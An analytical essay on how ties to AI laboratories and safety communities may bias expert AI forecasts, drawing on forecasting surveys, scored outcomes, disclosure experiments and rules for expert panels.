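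However, the safety group made up only 9.3 percent of respondents, and its averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that just seven people in it rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. They may have discussed these statements with each other, in which case the effective sample size would be less than seven.

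Field also tested how well respondents knew the safety community's vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned, and Field infers that explaining the basic ideas clearly would be a good starting point for communication about AI safety.

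That inference depends on knowledge producing concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and anyone who spends time with safety researchers will pick up their terms. Whether someone knows the phrase "instrumental convergence" may therefore depend as much on their network position as on how carefully they have considered the risk.

A survey could partly separate these explanations by asking people when they first became concerned about AI and when they first got to know others who were. Such memories are unreliable, and people may prefer to think that arguments persuaded them. Following the same people over time would be better. LEAP plans to repeat its questions for years, and some of its experts will change jobs in that time. If it also recorded new friendships and memberships, researchers could see whether a person's forecasts changed before or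 after their social ties did.

New ties usually bring new information, so stronger evidence of social influence would come from an expert who left a laboratory or safety group, kept up with the research, and gradually returned to the view she held before joining.

### Forecasts in mid-2026

LEAP has since included direct questions about AGI and catastrophe. The timeline question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026.

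The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and an even chance only by the late 2050s. Karger and colleagues report that the 2,778 researchers in an earlier AI Impacts survey gave a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. The two surveys' questions differ too much for these dates to show whether opinion has changed.

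In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

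Outsiders would catch up in this way if experts had learned something early that later became public. But superforecasters may just react more strongly to recent news. They also now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030.

In the next round, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the medians.

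| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since the XPT, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction and the table gives no overall probability averaged across the scenarios. The table does show how much an expert's risk estimate can depend on her timeline. If friends at a laboratory persuade her that rapid progress is likely, her estimate of the danger could rise even though they never discussed the danger and she feels only goodwill towards them.

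Superforecasters weren't always less worried than experts in this round. They gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent.

The institute's summary gives a single median for all experts on each of these questions. LEAP already records which panelists work at leading laboratories and which have links to effective altruism, so the institute could split the catastrophe forecasts by both. Comparing experts with and without links to effective altruism in the same kind of job would test community differences much more directly than the XPT's comparison of experts with superforecasters.

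## AI forecasts scored against what happened

Surveys can show that one group of experts expects more from AI than another, but only outcomes can show which group was right.

Even then, it matters which questions we score. In this invented example, three people forecast a set of possible AI advances, half of which happen. The last three columns show squared errors.

| Forecaster | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Error when it happens | Error when it doesn't | Average error |
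|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed insider | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Enthusiastic insider | 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Outsider | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Scoring only the advances that happened would rate an enthusiast as highly as an informed insider. Most AI capability questions with known answers have this problem, because AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The results are therefore better evidence of which forecasters were right than of why they were right. Occupation is also the only measure of closeness to the industry in these results.

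### Four surprises in AI and two in climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to AI's actual results on four measures.

| Measure | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
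| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the four results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent, and better language models drove all four. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, which an expert who expected fast progress in everything could have got by luck.

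Experts on climate technology made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. AI experts may well have known things that superforecasters didn't. But the climate results suggest that experts can expect too much of a technology they know well, so the AI experts may have been right partly because they were optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly.

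Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling forecasts helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

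The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the scores don't show which group's estimate of AI extinction risk is more credible. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons and energy, so a participant could have forecast AI very well and still had a mediocre overall score.

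### Mathematics in 2026

In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 75 percent by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50 percent. The best score at the time was 19 percent, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

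The question asks for the highest score reached by the deadline, which is still four years away, so the answer can't be lower than 94 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts gave a median forecast of 90 percent or more, and the rest are already too low. Since forecasts on LEAP hardly differed by employer, the industry staff probably made much the same mistake as the economists.

Other tests confirm that AI has become much better at mathematics. In October 2026 the First Proof project (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems from current mathematical research. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers, and the best system solved nine.

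LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. The median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers answers from August and September 2025, superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar forecasts. A year later, OpenAI published an AI solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

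LEAP's question about whether AI will solve a Millennium problem is still open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave a 2 percent probability for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that finding such a detail is "super satisfying". The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline.

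Todd, who is also on the panel, gave 7 percent for 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off", but its squared error will probably be less than 0.005, which is nearly perfect. Mayland suspects that the two-year rule may also have lowered other people's forecasts for 2030. If it did, those forecasts don't reliably show what the panel thought AI could do.

### When an insider's word was worth something

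Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was 40 percent, about twice the panel's median. A public statement by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis influenced him most. In January 2025, Hassabis said the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious claim or an exaggeration.

Other panelists ignored or dismissed the statement. Murphy and colleagues report that one wrote of "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Another panelist preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

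A rival laboratory produced the first solution about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. He had a vested interest, but he also had information, and forecasters who ignored him because of his interest missed what he knew. He had said it in an interview, so they didn't need a friend at DeepMind to hear it. If laboratory leaders often reveal this much in public, a private tie to a laboratory may add less to an AI expert's knowledge than a similar tie to a company would add to a financial analyst's.

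Technical expertise did not ensure accurate forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

The panel made similar mistakes about programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but such a small test makes the improvement look more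 sudden than it was.

By spring 2026, superforecasters were making almost the same errors as experts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent success, based on how long the tasks take humans. In a survey, the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

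### A more accurate group

The 421 people the AI Digest recruited to forecast what would happen in 2025 did better than most of these panels. The AI Digest publishes explanations of AI progress, and it recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that scored their forecasts, calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community.

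| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

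The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were too low, and those made afterwards were too high. The survey gave later respondents OpenAI's own figure for o3, about 24 percent, whereas Epoch AI measured 18.7 percent. OpenAI's more favourable figure may therefore have pushed the median towards the right answer.

Still, most LEAP members' forecasts would have been far too low. Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and says he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The newsletter's readers expected 40 percent a year earlier.

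Respondents also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of those ranges contained it, but for revenue and public concern, only 65 percent did.

These results suggest that belonging to a community worried and excited about AI doesn't necessarily make someone a poor forecaster. But the respondents chose to take part, and they may have been more skilled or interested than the community's average member. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those with later timelines and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks therefore gave little indication of whose AI timeline to trust.

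### Company leaders, scored two ways

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion. But he also published his own wrong forecasts, most of which predicted slower progress than occurred. The ranking is hard to reconcile with the popular view that people in the industry mainly produce hype.

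Prominent forecasters look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which by September 2026 had settled five of the "loudest" public predictions about AI and marked four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also marks Amodei's claim as false, and marks a prediction by the sceptic Gary Marcus about AI's limits in 2025 as correct.

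The difference comes partly from the scoring. If a leader predicts something within six months and it takes 12, the ledger records a miss, while Todd's rule treats the prediction as fairly good. The ledger also favors striking predictions that failed, because they are easier to remember than dull ones that came true. Five predictions are far too few to calculate anyone's accuracy, but Todd's ranking is also limited, because it is one person's summary and the leaders mostly didn't answer the same questions.

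A bigger problem is that Todd's ranking by accuracy is also a ranking by optimism, and optimistic forecasts were bound to score better in a period of fast progress. Todd explains his own errors by saying he had seen progress speed up in 2024 but wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. That explanation doesn't involve inside information.

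Outsiders could have extended that trend using public data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* similarly drew a straight line through AI models' forecasting scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that the models had probably matched skilled human forecasters.

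People close to the laboratories may have forecast well because everyone around them took the trend seriously. If so, their ties gave them a useful assumption rather than better information. The same assumption would make them too optimistic if progress slowed, and they might notice late because their friends would share it.

### Money, jobs and disasters

People who forecast AI benchmarks accurately haven't reliably forecast AI's effects on the world as well. The newsletter's readers underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

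Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. In May 2025, Amodei warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within one to five years, which could still happen.

The readers' largest relative error was about public opinion. The number of Americans they expected to name technology as the country's biggest problem was more than three times the actual number. Someone whose friends all worry about AI could easily overestimate how much other people worry about it. However, the survey didn't ask about friends, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

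The forecasters' fear of AI didn't lead them to exaggerate every danger. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. The higher rating is weak evidence about the danger itself, because OpenAI sets its own ratings.

Self-driving cars should provide a better test of whether experts are too optimistic. LEAP's median expert expects them to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expects 8 percent. Mayland thinks the experts give too little weight to regulation and the difficulty of expanding from city to city. If he is right, the experts will have overestimated how fast people can put AI to use, even while underestimating what it can do.

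Another group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. Outcomes will never separate the groups so clearly on extinction. If humanity survives AI until 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent over the AI experts' 3 percent by only 1.03 to 1.

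## Tests of disclosure and of rules on who sits on a panel

Organisers who need an AI forecast now can't wait for outcomes to show which experts were biased. They can instead tell readers about the experts' ties, or consider those ties when choosing the experts. Psychologists have run many experiments on disclosure, nearly all about money. Researchers have tested rules on panel membership far less, so most of what we know about them comes from how existing panels work.

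### Advice that got worse after a warning

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The experimenters split 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

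Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and only half of their estimators learned this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's pay rewards | Estimator knows | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's answer | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
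| High answers | No | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High answers | Yes | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest added about $3 to what they privately believed, compared with about $7 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the $4 increase in the advice.

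The average answer in the bottom row is almost exactly right by accident, because people tend to underestimate coins in jars and the inflated advice cancelled that out. Individual estimators still did worse than in the other two conditions, probably because some accepted the advice and others disregarded most of it, so the average alone would make disclosure look like a success.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using houses, whose prices people judge better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high answers suggested $236,000 when their conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in a handwritten statement. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice significantly this time, but they still earned less than those who knew nothing of it, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and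 Sah, 2011).

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once the listener has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report mixed evidence for the first explanation, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosure. They report strong evidence for the second, as participants in a follow-up thought it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict.

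The professor who forecast 2031 gains nothing when a reader believes her, so she has little reason to exaggerate strategically. But the feeling of permission could still affect her. After telling everyone that four of her former students work at AI laboratories, she may worry less about whether she has corrected for any bias from those ties. Nobody has tested this with forecasters.

### What readers do with a declaration

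*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews a decade of experiments on people who receive advice. In one, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. Eight percent took the ticket when he made no recommendation, and 20 percent when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did. Passengers who were told about the bonus trusted him less, but they didn't want to deprive him of it or imply that he was biased.

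Sah found the same pattern with non-financial conflicts, so the pattern could apply to friendships. The pressure depends on the adviser being present. In a similar experiment, 84 percent of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally, compared with 52 percent when a third party disclosed it. An official reading a survey report is under no such pressure, but a minister questioning an adviser in person may be.

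Disclosing a bias can also make an adviser seem more expert. In recorded consultations about prostate cancer, some surgeons told patients that surgeons are biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71 percent of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26 percent of the other surgeons' patients. The surgeons who disclosed the bias may have differed in other ways. In a randomised experiment with an actor playing the surgeon, the gap was much smaller, but participants who heard the disclosure still chose surgery more often, at 74 percent against 65 percent. They also rated the surgeon as more expert.

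This is likely to be a bigger problem with social ties than with payments. A forecaster who says "I worked with the people who built this model" discloses a tie but also claims expertise, and the claim may be justified, since people with ties sometimes know more.

Readers may also ignore declarations. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. Most remembered the information, but they trusted their doctors as much as patients who got an ordinary letter did. This may be because sick people can't easily change doctors. Journal reviewers don't have that constraint, but *Study* (Maderer 2019), a Carnegie Mellon University news report, describes research in which authors' declarations made no difference to how reviewers rated their papers.

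Disclosure is hard to use partly because readers can't tell how large a correction to make. Suppose the professor's forecast of 2031 appears beside a full list of her ties. A reader could add one year, or five, or none if the ties mean that she knows more. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure has worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. AI experts mostly believe their own forecasts, so their readers will rarely get such a clear signal.

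### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better if advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help someone guess the number of filled dots in a grid. The advisers could choose to be paid for accurate guesses or to earn more from guesses that were much too high.

| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who chose the conflict | 63% | 33% |
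| Average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Listeners who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure backfired in an earlier version of this game, in which advisers couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. In this version they could, and disclosure helped mainly because fewer advisers accepted the conflict. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, although refusing cost them money on average.

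This benefit applies less to social ties. An academic can turn down a consulting contract to avoid declaring it, but she can't undo having taught four people who now work at AI laboratories. A rule might still affect later choices, such as whether to accept a laboratory's invitation to a private retreat. It could also leave people less informed by discouraging useful conversations with insiders.

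*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers saw their setting as one that puts clients first, and increased it when they thought self-interest came first. A tournament that scores people for accuracy is probably closer to a setting that puts clients first than a television interview is.

Readers can also use a declaration better if they have something to compare the advice with. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had unconflicted advice. This happened only when both advisers' positions were disclosed, both pieces of advice arrived together, and the conflicted advice was plainly biased. An organiser can arrange the first two conditions but not the third, because a forecast of 2031 isn't plainly biased and may be right.

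### How much goes undeclared

All these experiments assume that people declare their conflicts. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked whether researchers do. They took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules, which is the previous three to five years.

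Forty-nine percent of the papers had at least one such tie, but only 13 percent carried a declaration of competing interests. Counting every tie that a reader could find elsewhere in the paper, such as in the acknowledgements, raised the figure only to 20 percent. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie.

Academic editors handled 167 of the papers, and for 35 percent of these the editor also had a recent industry tie. The published papers disclosed none of these ties. Editors handled only about six papers by their own recent co-authors, and all of these editors had industry ties.

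The 49 percent figure is the share of papers with at least one author who had a tie. Only 21 percent of all authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration. But the search missed a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared it with editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

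The count covers social media research, a neighbouring field, and nobody has done one for AI forecasts. Companies control the data in both fields, so ties to them may be similar, but many forecasters publish on websites and forums that have no disclosure rules.

AI policy has at least one documented case of undisclosed affiliations. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with seventeen authors, argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article left out. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. An October 2024 update said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't identify those affiliations.

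Casper and colleagues call this a red flag. They also disagree with the article's conclusion, which gave them a reason to look for undisclosed affiliations. The omission is a clear failure of disclosure, but it isn't evidence that the affiliations changed the argument. Casper and colleagues count twelve of the seventeen co-authors as having no such affiliations, and those twelve signed the same text. The twelve did have a social tie to the other five through co-authorship, but no standard disclosure form would have required them to report it.

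### What a declaration of social ties could contain

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own declaration of competing interests is a good model. Two of them disclose that Google paid for their accommodation at a conference in 2021 and that they gave a paid talk at Amazon. One reports a role on a Meta grant from which he received nothing. They also suggest that independent researchers replace the usual "no competing interests" with a sentence listing the kinds of tie they don't have.

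A forecaster could similarly list past employers, recent co-authors and former students who now work at AI companies. Forecasters should also disclose ties to AI safety groups and to the industry's campaigning critics, so that the form doesn't cover only industry ties. They could say whether a close friend or relative works in any of these places, without giving a name. It might be most useful to ask forecasters whose timeline they rely on, as Clarke proposed.

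Anyone can look up co-authors, and many people list their former employers online. But declaring a friendship or relationship also reveals something about another person, who may not have agreed to it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues built their data entirely from public sources and still decided not to release it, because they couldn't adequately hide people's identities.

A declaration can also harm someone who has done nothing wrong. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found in six experiments that having to disclose a conflict damaged the relationship between advisers who gave good advice and the people they advised. A forecaster whose sister works at an AI laboratory could face the same penalty, and opponents could cite her job to dismiss a forecast they dislike without answering it. Forecasters who expect this treatment will not declare such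 ties.

The organiser could instead collect the declarations in confidence and publish only group results. For example, a report might say that the median date was 2036 among the twenty experts with close ties to AI companies and 2041 among the thirty without. The information would then come from a third party, as Sah recommends, and no individual's ties would be revealed as long as the groups were large enough.

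Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a close tie. In an experiment by Bruton and Sacco, people who reviewed others' financial declarations tended to be influenced by their own interests or their institution's. AI forecasting is a small field, and anyone who knows it well enough to judge the declarations is probably friends with some of the people making them.

### Excluding experts and letting some back in

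The FDA screens its advisory committee members for conflicts of interest before each meeting. It excludes a member who has a conflict unless it grants a waiver, which it can do if the interest is minor or remote, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict.

Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs a consumer group, says in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024) that the FDA appears to exclude more panel members for conflicts of interest than it admits with waivers. The waivers are public and cause controversy, while the reasons for exclusions usually stay secret. He compares judging the FDA's screening by its waivers to "evaluating the effectiveness of a sieve by the items that slipped through".

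Even the exceptions are secret for ties that only create an appearance of partiality. A study by Xu, Lurie and colleagues found no association between such ties and how members voted. Lurie calls this reassuring but admits that the study could have missed an effect.

A 2007 law also tried to limit exceptions by requiring the FDA to reduce its rate of waivers each year until 2012. Congress then dropped the limit, partly because of complaints that committees couldn't find enough experts. In April 2025, the FDA separately announced that it would limit committee membership for employees of the companies it regulates wherever the law allows.

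Panels that write medical guidelines often cap the number of members with conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) recommends that members with conflicts make up no more than a minority and that the chair have none. The invented panels described earlier give some support for a cap, because three insiders and seven outsiders had a lower error than ten outsiders. The rule about the chair also makes sense if the person everyone listens to has the most influence on a group's conclusion.

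A cap is simple to apply to payments, which a member either received or didn't. Social ties range from an old classmate to a spouse, so the organiser has to decide how close a tie must be to count, and a slight change in that threshold could turn a minority of tied members into a majority.

### Two international panels on AI

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI relies mainly on balance among its members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and has the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country. It also lists independence and scientific rigour among the panel's principles.

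The panel has 40 members, who will serve until February 2029. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports. The final list is balanced by geography and gender, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

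A panel can be balanced geographically without being balanced between networks. A researcher from Senegal and one from Latvia may have had the same doctoral supervisor or spent a year at the same laboratory. The limit on affiliations would rule out three members who work for one company, but it would allow ten who used to work there.

Governments have worried more about experts' ties to other governments. The United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel's members. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A government that wants to sell AI or restrict a rival's AI has an interest in what the panel concludes.

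In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". A member who knows a company's donor is at least two steps from the company, so how much weight these ties deserve depends on how close they are. They don't show that the panel got anything wrong, but rules on nationality and affiliation don't cover ties of this kind.

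The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, gives different roles to people with different ties. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, commented on drafts. The chair and the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

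The companies could therefore point out mistakes without controlling the text. This arrangement guards against bias from employment better than bias from friendship, because an independent author may have close friends among the company staff who send comments. Bengio has taught many people who now work in the industry and has also warned publicly about the dangers of AI, so a count of his ties wouldn't predict which way they bias him.

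### How much the choice of experts can matter

Energy researchers have measured how a forecast changes with the kind of expert the organiser picks. In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined three surveys of American and European experts on the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After adjusting for differences between the surveys, they found that public-sector experts expected costs 14 percent higher than academics did, and industry experts 32 percent higher than academics.

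Suppose the academics' forecasts average 100 and the industry experts' average 132. A panel of eight academics and two industry experts would average about 106, and a panel of two academics and eight industry experts would average about 126. The organiser could raise the forecast by 18 percent by choosing the second panel over the first, even if no expert changed their forecast.

The people closest to nuclear power were the most pessimistic about its cost, which loyalty to the industry wouldn't explain. Perhaps they had seen more projects go over budget. They may also have had a reason to stress the costs if they hoped for more public support. The forecasts are for 2030, so we can't yet tell who was right.

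The pattern didn't hold for solar power. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2015) repeated the analysis with five surveys of solar experts and found that the type of employer made no difference to the experts' central estimates. In LEAP, industry staff and academics gave similar forecasts for AI, which looks more like the solar result than the nuclear one. An organiser can't assume that adding people from industry will move a forecast, or know in advance which way it would move.

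### The knowledge that exclusion removes

A strict rule against social ties would exclude most of the people who know the subject. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' data, researchers with six or more papers on social media in the leading journals almost always had an industry tie. The rule might exclude an even larger share of experts in AI. Earlier research found that a quarter of researchers at leading institutions move to industry. If they do so independently of one another, someone with ten former colleagues from such institutions has about a 94 percent chance that at least one of them has moved.

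Those who remained might be less informed, and they wouldn't necessarily be neutral. Some people have no friends in the industry because they dislike it and avoid it. A panel of people without industry friends could end up like Team B, whose members were independent of the CIA but shared a view.

Publication records probably exaggerate how much knowledge a panel would lose by excluding experts with close ties. A researcher may publish in *Science* because a company gave her data that others couldn't get, so her record may partly reflect her access to data. But the NIH grant reviewers with the closest links to applicants also judged quality better, so the panel would still lose some knowledge.

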